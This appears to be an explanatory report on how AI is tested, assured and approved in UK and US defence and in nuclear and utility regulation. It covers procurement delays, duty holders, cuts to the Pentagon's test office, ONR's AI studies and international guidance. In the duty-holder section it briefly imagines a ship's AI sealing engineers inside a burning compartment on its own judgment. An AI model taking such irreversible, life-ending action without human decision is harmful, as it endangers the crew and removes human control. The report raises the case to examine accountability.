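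Großwald's *UK MoD Statistics* (2026) reports that the MOD dropped the section on major projects from its 2026 contract statistics, which may make progress harder to check. The same statistics show that the ministry awarded 51% of its new contracts without competition in 2025/26, the highest share in a decade. Skipping competition can save time, but the buyer learns less about the alternatives.

### What held British projects up

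The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) describes many causes of delay that have little to do with testing AI. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the committee about contracts with thousands of pages of requirements that two sets of lawyers argue over before anyone builds anything. The Ministry of Defence also tended to settle technical details too early. Start-ups that needed regular income could not always survive the wait.

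A company that won a contract might then be unable to get the data it needed. Contractors or allies held much of it, and a lot of the rest was not in a form developers could use to train AI. Small firms had trouble getting security clearance for their staff. Faculty, a British AI company, said that clearance had improved but that certifying a small firm's computer systems was still "a key blocker" to using even moderately sensitive data. The ministry had also missed its target of providing cloud computing for secret work by the end of 2022.

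Skills were another problem. Witnesses said defence paid AI specialists well below the market rate, though the ministry had since introduced extra pay of up to £18,000 a year for some digital staff. The think tank RAND Europe pointed out that technical knowledge was concentrated in Dstl and the Defence AI Centre, while the people who decided what to buy worked elsewhere.

The committee found that the ministry ran small experiments well but struggled to turn them into equipment the forces could use at scale, and it recommended a dedicated fund for this. The vehicle finder could pass every test and still not reach the analysts because nobody had a budget to buy it.

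Later events also suggest that a lack of money was one cause of delay. The government's Defence Investment Plan came out in late June 2026, months later than expected, according to Shephard Media's *Nuclear costs crowd out key defence priorities in UK investment plan*. Jones (2026), in *£11.8bn in 10 days*, reports a minister's claim that the plan produced £11.8 billion of contracts in ten days. Contracts on that scale take longer than ten days to negotiate, so some of those projects had probably been waiting for funds.

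Few of the committee's complaints are about assurance. The committee notes that JSP 936, the MOD's AI directive, barely mentions pace. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, also told it that officials try so hard to avoid purchases they will regret that they overlook the capability they lose by being too cautious.

The committee didn't look closely at whether assurance causes delay, so its report doesn't establish that the delay is small. The committee left questions of safety and reliability to a House of Lords committee that had already studied them. Its own witnesses gave evidence in February and March 2024, before the ministry published the directive, so they could hardly say whether the directive slowed them down. The report is good evidence that contracts, data, computing and skills all caused delay, but it doesn't estimate how many months each one added, so it can't be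 used to work out assurance's share.

Clearing staff and certifying computers are also forms of assurance, but they concern people and networks rather than the behaviour of an AI system. The government has promised to reduce the burden of defence standards, the technical rules that suppliers must meet, according to Burges Salmon's *The SDR 2025 top 5 takeaways for customers and suppliers in defence*. It has also promised more access to affordable test and evaluation, according to WiredGov's *2025*. Some suppliers may therefore have lost time because they couldn't get enough testing.

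### Has testing delayed weapons programmes?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined this question more directly in 2015, when it reviewed how the Pentagon's independent test office oversaw weapons programmes. It found few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule. In its own analyses from the same decade, the test office attributed most delays to faults that tests had exposed, and only rarely to running the tests. The office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which GAO did not share.

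Project schedules can make testing look like the cause of a delay when it only revealed a fault. Suppose winter test flights show that an army's AI system for finding vehicles fails in snow, and the supplier needs three months to fix it. The schedule will show a three-month delay at the testing stage, although the cause is that the training photographs contained no snow. Without the flights, the army would have discovered the fault later, perhaps after losing a convoy.

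The audits mostly concern conventional weapons such as aircraft, ships and missiles. Testing could take a larger share of the schedule for an AI model that changes every month, because each new version may need some tests of its own.

Testing late can be expensive. The Pentagon bought F-35 fighters while their flight tests were still under way, and modifying the aircraft it had already received cost more than a billion dollars. But pilots got aircraft to train on years earlier, and that cost alone doesn't establish whether more testing at the start would have made the whole programme faster.

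Patriot is a better example of lost trust leading to lost use, because the shootdowns of 2003 led the Air Force to restrict it tightly. But this is only one case, and tests alone would not have prevented the shootdowns, since somebody had to act on the results.

### Testing, waiting and repeating work

People who complain that assurance is slow may be talking about the time it takes to run tests, the wait for somebody to approve the results, or the work that teams repeat because they can't reuse earlier evidence. The army needs to know which it is dealing with, because the remedies differ. Here is an invented timetable for the vehicle finder:

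| Activity | Weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeing the contract | 20 |
| Clearing the supplier's staff and obtaining data | 10 |
| Flying the tests and analysing the results | 4 |
| Waiting for the approval board to meet | 8 |
| Repeating the tests for a second brigade | 6 |

If the army abolished the tests and the board, it would save 18 of the 48 weeks but have no evidence. It could instead have the board meet weekly, which would cut the wait for the board to about a week. If the second brigade flew the same drone over similar terrain, it might also need only a week to check the differences. The army would then save 12 weeks and keep the evidence. A supporter of early fielding could fairly reply that the other six weeks matter in a war. The army should then debate those six weeks and which tests it could safely postpone.

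How long a tool waits for approval depends heavily on the number of reviewers. Suppose ten tools a month need approval and each reviewer can handle two a month. Ten reviewers would have time to spare. With only three, the backlog would grow by four tools a month and reach 48 after a year. A new tool would then wait eight months for a review that takes two weeks. The army could fix most of the delay by hiring more reviewers, though project teams would blame the review itself.

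Repeated work is harder to see, because each team counts it as its own testing. In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases, because their policies didn't require it. They could miss useful contract terms on testing or data rights and repeat one another's mistakes. k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast* reports that GAO studied 13 purchases and identified six recurring difficulties: testing, access to experts, data rights, mismatched timetables, unclear requirements and opaque prices. The list shows that testing causes trouble for buyers, but not that it causes most of the delay.

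Britain risks similar duplication because of the gap CSIS found between the AI Model Arena and later assurance. A supplier might prove its model's accuracy in the arena, then have to prove it again to a project team. The team can judge whether the arena results still apply only if it can see them and the test conditions.

To find out whether assurance slows or speeds adoption, an army could record when each project requested a tool, signed the contract, started and finished testing, received approval and put the tool into use. It should also record the hours that testers and reviewers worked, to separate work from waiting. It should record withdrawals too, because an army that fields a tool after one month and withdraws it for repairs the next may get a working version later than an army that spent three months testing first.

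## Who should decide that a system is ready?

Someone has to weigh the harm of holding the vehicle finder back against the risk of using it too soon. In the armed forces, that person usually works for the organisation that wants the tool. By contrast, a company that runs a nuclear power station has to convince an outside regulator, which can refuse permission and does not profit from selling the electricity.

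### Duty holders in the UK armed forces

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. The MOD has since managed such risks through duty holders, named people who are accountable for the risk to life from an activity and have to keep that risk as low as reasonably practicable.

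Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, describe who may accept risk in the Royal Navy. More senior duty holders may accept more serious risks. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks but has to refer major ones upwards. In an emergency, the officer may break a safety rule for military reasons without asking, but is accountable for the result, however many lives were at risk.

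In the Navy, equipment teams show that a ship or weapon is safe to operate, and training organisations show that the crew can operate it safely. Equipment teams do this by defending a safety case and getting a certificate from the Naval Authority, which sets the technical standards. Spayne and colleagues compare these two kinds of evidence to a car's annual roadworthiness test and a driver's licence.

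An AI system that makes its own decisions doesn't fit this division. Suppose the vehicle finder also chose where the drone lands. The equipment team could certify the motors, but its usual way of certifying software doesn't work for learned behaviour. The training organisation knows how to examine a pilot, but not how to check several thousand training photographs. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose that someone with data science expertise also certify that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". The existing checks on hardware and people would continue.

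They illustrate the difficulty by imagining a ship on which an AI system detects a fire, concludes that the engineers in the compartment can't put it out or escape in time, and seals them in to save the ship. A chief engineer might have made the same choice. But the duty holder who approved the system would have to answer for a decision that nobody could have written down in advance.

The researchers were still interviewing duty holders, designers and others about the proposal when they wrote, and they expected that some systems would never earn the new certificate. In their earlier interviews with 20 people from the MOD and industry, most interviewees confused autonomous systems with automated ones, which follow fixed rules. Someone who makes that mistake may approve an AI system on evidence that is adequate only for a simple automated device, such as a smoke alarm. The interviewees agreed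 that people should be able to turn a system's autonomy up or down, so a duty holder could approve one setting and refuse a higher one.

A duty holder has a strong personal reason to ask hard questions and usually knows what the unit needs, whereas the MOD's Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee assurance across a whole organisation. But a duty holder may also be under pressure to deliver the activity that creates the risk. The duty holder system grew out of accidents with equipment, so it is better suited to the risk of a drone falling on someone than to the risk of software failing to detect a truck. The duty holder may never hear about the missed truck unless somebody describes it as a risk to life.

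### The Pentagon's independent test office

The United States has long had a more independent check, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross write in an August 2026 letter that Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). According to an earlier statement from Warren's office, Congress had not been getting the information it needed to oversee weapons programmes (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*).

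The armed services run most of the tests themselves. The office reviews their plans, watches the tests and reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether each weapon works in realistic conditions. It can't veto a weapon, so its influence depends on good information and on people reading its reports.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The office's contractors had to leave within seven days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

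Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were filled before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's lower figure of 94 staff in all, but the office lost more than half its people by either count.

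GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cut streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. By January 2026 the number of authorised civilian posts had recovered from 30 to 45, though unevenly. GAO counts nine posts in the cyber programme, down from ten before the cut, and five in land warfare, down from 19. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. It had about two programmes for each authorised post before the cut, nearly six just after it, and about four once there were 45 posts. These ratios are rough because the post counts include administrative staff but exclude military posts.

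Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office covered only 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual procurement steps. Staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid legally required testing. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, even though the department wants to be "AI-first".

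The remaining staff took on programmes outside their expertise, with particular gaps in electronic warfare. They lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because the contractors who managed it had left. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The senior executives who left had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which helped when the office had bad news for a military service.

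Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Former officials cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accept that it could speed up fielding but warn that independent oversight could be lost. GAO concluded that the loss of staff makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a case where this has happened, but with fewer people looking for faults, outsiders would also be less likely to hear of such a case.

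Hegseth defended his wider reforms in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the acquisition risk is wasting money on a failed project, but less so for operational testing, which is how the Pentagon finds out what will go wrong in operations. Unless the services do more of that testing themselves, cutting the office probably increases both risks.

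By mid-2026 the office was analysing its own workload in response to questions from Congress. It had missed a 60-day deadline to report on how the cut affected its testing. Congress had also passed a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and Warren and Norcross argue that the department isn't complying. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office's public annual reports then disappeared from its website. Because the office has no veto, losing these reports may matter as much as losing the posts.

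The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly with a much smaller independent test office. The June memorandum that Kane and Chaudhry criticise did not put any other office in charge of assurance.

### What the nuclear regulator's study found

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, doesn't keep a list of approved technologies, so an operator may use AI if it can show in a safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR decides whether to accept the argument.

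ONR commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to study how hard that would be. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) starts from the fact that AI systems lack a complete specification. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead of using AI. Without that specification, they can't list every way the AI might fail.

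Testing fills this gap poorly. If an ordinary program handles pipe temperatures of 300 and 310 degrees correctly, an engineer who has read the code can usually be confident about 305. But an image model may read two X-rays correctly and misread a third that looks almost the same. Testers therefore can't assume much about inputs they haven't tried, and there are far too many possible images to try them all.

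The British nuclear industry normally justifies software by showing that the developers followed good practice throughout and by having independent assessors examine the finished product. Both methods are weaker for AI, because good practice for developing it is still changing and the assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside. A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to justify, since someone would have to show that every possible change is safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases, and mainly considers models that stop learning before deployment.

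Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. But this doesn't rule AI out. Using a robot that sometimes drops things might still be safer than sending a person to clear a room where they would receive a dangerous dose of radiation. The operator has to show that the AI removes more risk than it adds, and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

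### Why the analysis starts from the whole plant

Since nobody can fully specify or test the AI component, Adelard advises operators to begin with everything around it. Adelard calls the whole an "AI-modulated system" because the more common term, "AI-enabled", implies that the AI is an improvement before anyone has shown it. The system includes sensors, connected computers, operators and maintenance staff, as well as the people who chose the training data and the company that hosts the model. The operator works out what each part does, how it could fail, and what would then limit the harm.

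Suppose an AI model warns when a cooling pump is overheating, and a simple thermal switch shuts the pump down if nobody acts. The model misses one overheating in 20, and the switch fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both protections fail together once in 20,000 overheatings, which may be good enough even though the model alone is poor. Now suppose both depend on the same temperature sensor, which is broken during one overheating in 500. The pump then goes unprotected at least 40 times as often. An engineer who examined only the AI model would not discover this, but one who drew a diagram of the plant might see it in a few minutes.

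Adelard warns that an operator may become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors that they had no realistic chance of catching. Designers can sometimes help by biasing the AI towards harmless mistakes. For instance, a facial recognition system on a door can refuse entry when a match is uncertain.

An army could use this method for the vehicle finder. If the analyst, the drone's radar and the tool all struggle in woodland, the army may have no safeguards there, even though it has three in open fields.

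### The regulator's trials with industry

ONR has also tested its rules on specific proposals, which it calls regulatory sandboxing. In a 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency discussed AI for plant maintenance and for robots in confined spaces, according to Operations Engineer. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the regulators admitted at the time they had little established good practice to judge AI against.

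ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a larger project that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. One group considered AI that examines X-rays of welds for flaws, and the other considered AI that characterises nuclear waste, for example by separating intermediate-level items from low-level ones. Both were narrow systems that learn from labelled examples and don't keep learning in service. The ideas came from four organisations, including Sellafield, which manages much of Britain's nuclear waste, and Rolls-Royce Submarines.

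Regulators and operators met in workshops that ranged from two-hour online sessions to full days in person. They drafted mock assurance cases around three claims and asked what evidence would support each. The examples for the weld system are invented.

| Claim | What the operator might have to show |
| --- | --- |
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | The smallest crack the system must find, in which metals and thicknesses |
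| The system meets them at the start | Results on X-rays of welds whose flaws the testers already know |
| The system will go on meeting them | A plan for retesting after the site buys a new X-ray machine |

The participants also compared the AI with conventional methods. They found no fundamental reason either proposal would be incompatible with existing nuclear rules. ONR adds that the findings are not a formal regulatory position, and that whether a real system could meet the safety requirements would depend on its detailed design and use. The workshops examined arguments based on limited information, so they are reasonable evidence that the rules can accommodate AI, but not that either system is good enough. ONR plans to review progress with its partners after about a year.

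ONR wants industry to move gradually from uses with little autonomy and minor consequences to more ambitious ones. It also suggests extra protective measures during early operation, while people are still learning about the risks. This is close to the case for extending trust in stages, except that an outsider decides when the system moves to the next stage.

But ONR's independence has limits too. It has a duty to help the companies it regulates grow, and a government fund that encourages the use of AI paid for the project. A regulator might also find it hard to reject a proposal after working on it with its owners for months. To address this, ONR (2026) leaves any later decision on a real system to a separate, independent team.

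### AI in power stations and waterworks

Water and electricity companies generally don't have to defend each new piece of control software to a regulator the way a nuclear operator might, so they have to rely more on their own judgement and on published advice. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical plant such as valves, pumps and turbines. The guidance has four principles, and its worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures, which could easily belong to a power company.

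A company should know how AI fails before connecting it to anything. The model may become less accurate when the plant changes, or raise so many false alarms that operators start to ignore them. It may also give convincing but false answers, which is why the agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Staff need to keep the skills to run the plant without AI and to check its output by other means. An engineer who gets a warning about a generator bearing could measure the vibration, check the temperature, or go and listen to it.

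The company should first ask whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. In the example, the AI has to predict failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. These targets are useful because the company can compare them with what a simpler alarm achieves. But the only risk in the example is replacing parts too early. A missed failure could black out a town, so a real assessment should also set a maximum number of misses. The example requires false alarms to be "rare" but gives no number.

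The second principle also covers data and suppliers. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant's network send generator readings out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the network. An attacker who took over the model could then give bad advice but couldn't use that connection to control the generator. The company should also make the supplier disclose any AI features, report signs that the AI gives improper advice, and let the company switch those features off. Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, so a company might otherwise acquire it without deciding to.

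Senior managers, plant engineers and cybersecurity staff should agree who is responsible for the AI, and test it continually. For the generator, they might decide in advance who can approve a new version of the model, and test that version on old records of known failures before using it on live data.

The company should monitor the AI, include it in its emergency plans, and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. If the generator model stops working, the engineers can go back to servicing the machine on fixed dates. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, partly because the AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

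This advice is sensible, and a small water company could follow much of it without hiring an AI expert. But it is not binding, so the company that wants the savings also decides whether it has done enough.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, which it classes as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Suppliers of these systems will generally assess their own compliance, which makes the Act less strict than nuclear regulation, although national authorities can intervene later.

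The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A gas company using the digger-spotting tool to protect its pipeline could therefore fall under the Act, while an army using the same software to find targets would not. The exclusion reflects EU countries' control over their own security rather than a judgement that military AI is safer.

### What independence protects against, and what it costs

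The best reason to have an outside judge is that the people who want a system are under pressure to approve it. A commander who has promised the vehicle finder by March will face complaints immediately if it is late. If it works badly, the harm may come months later, in another unit, and people may never trace it to the tool. An outside judge with no deadline can look at the same woodland results and say no. The judge may also have seen another unit's tool fail in the same way.

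However, a regulator can have the opposite bias, towards too much caution. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that Britain's nuclear system has this bias because it "punishes failure but cannot reward success". It also criticises regulators and companies for hiding behind complicated procedures. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. An outside regulator for military AI would probably be too cautious as well, because approving a bad tool would lead to an inquiry, while any soldiers killed in an ambush because it delayed a good tool would rarely appear in its statistics.

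Regulators may also lack skills. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) warned of a "cliff-edge drop" in ONR's capability as staff retire, and described the MOD's own nuclear safety regulator as under-resourced. Both regulators need people who understand AI as well as reactors, and must compete for them with companies that pay more. The regulators who took part in ONR's seven months of workshops learned about AI from the operators and outside experts, but this won't make up for the loss of retiring inspectors.

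Secrecy is a weaker objection to independent assessment than it seems. The Pentagon's test office has overseen classified weapons for decades, and the MOD's nuclear safety regulator took part in ONR's project alongside the company that builds reactors for British submarines. Both bodies are inside defence and have security-cleared staff, but they are independent of the people who run the programmes. They need guaranteed access to data and secure rooms, and the test office lost some of that access in 2025.

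An army could keep much of the benefit of independence by having different people judge the evidence and decide whether to accept the risk. Independent testers would report how well the vehicle finder works in each setting and note that nobody has tested it in snow, but they would not tell the commander whether to use it. A duty holder who knows the military need could still approve it for the winter front, but would have to sign a statement that accepts those limits and expires in the spring. The testers would send their findings to the duty holder's superiors and, in secret if necessary, to a committee of the legislature.

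For some uses, the outside judge should be able to veto the system. A veto makes most sense where delay does little harm and the people at risk have no say, as when a company wants AI to control a chemical plant beside a town, or an army wants to fly a new autonomous drone over its own country in peacetime. It makes least sense for a unit under attack, because the unit's only alternative may be worse than the system.

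Either arrangement works only if the people being judged can't leave the judge short of staff. Congress gave the Pentagon's test office a legal duty to oversee testing and a Senate-confirmed director, but a two-page memorandum removed three-quarters of its authorised civilian posts. A legal minimum for staff numbers would be harder to remove.
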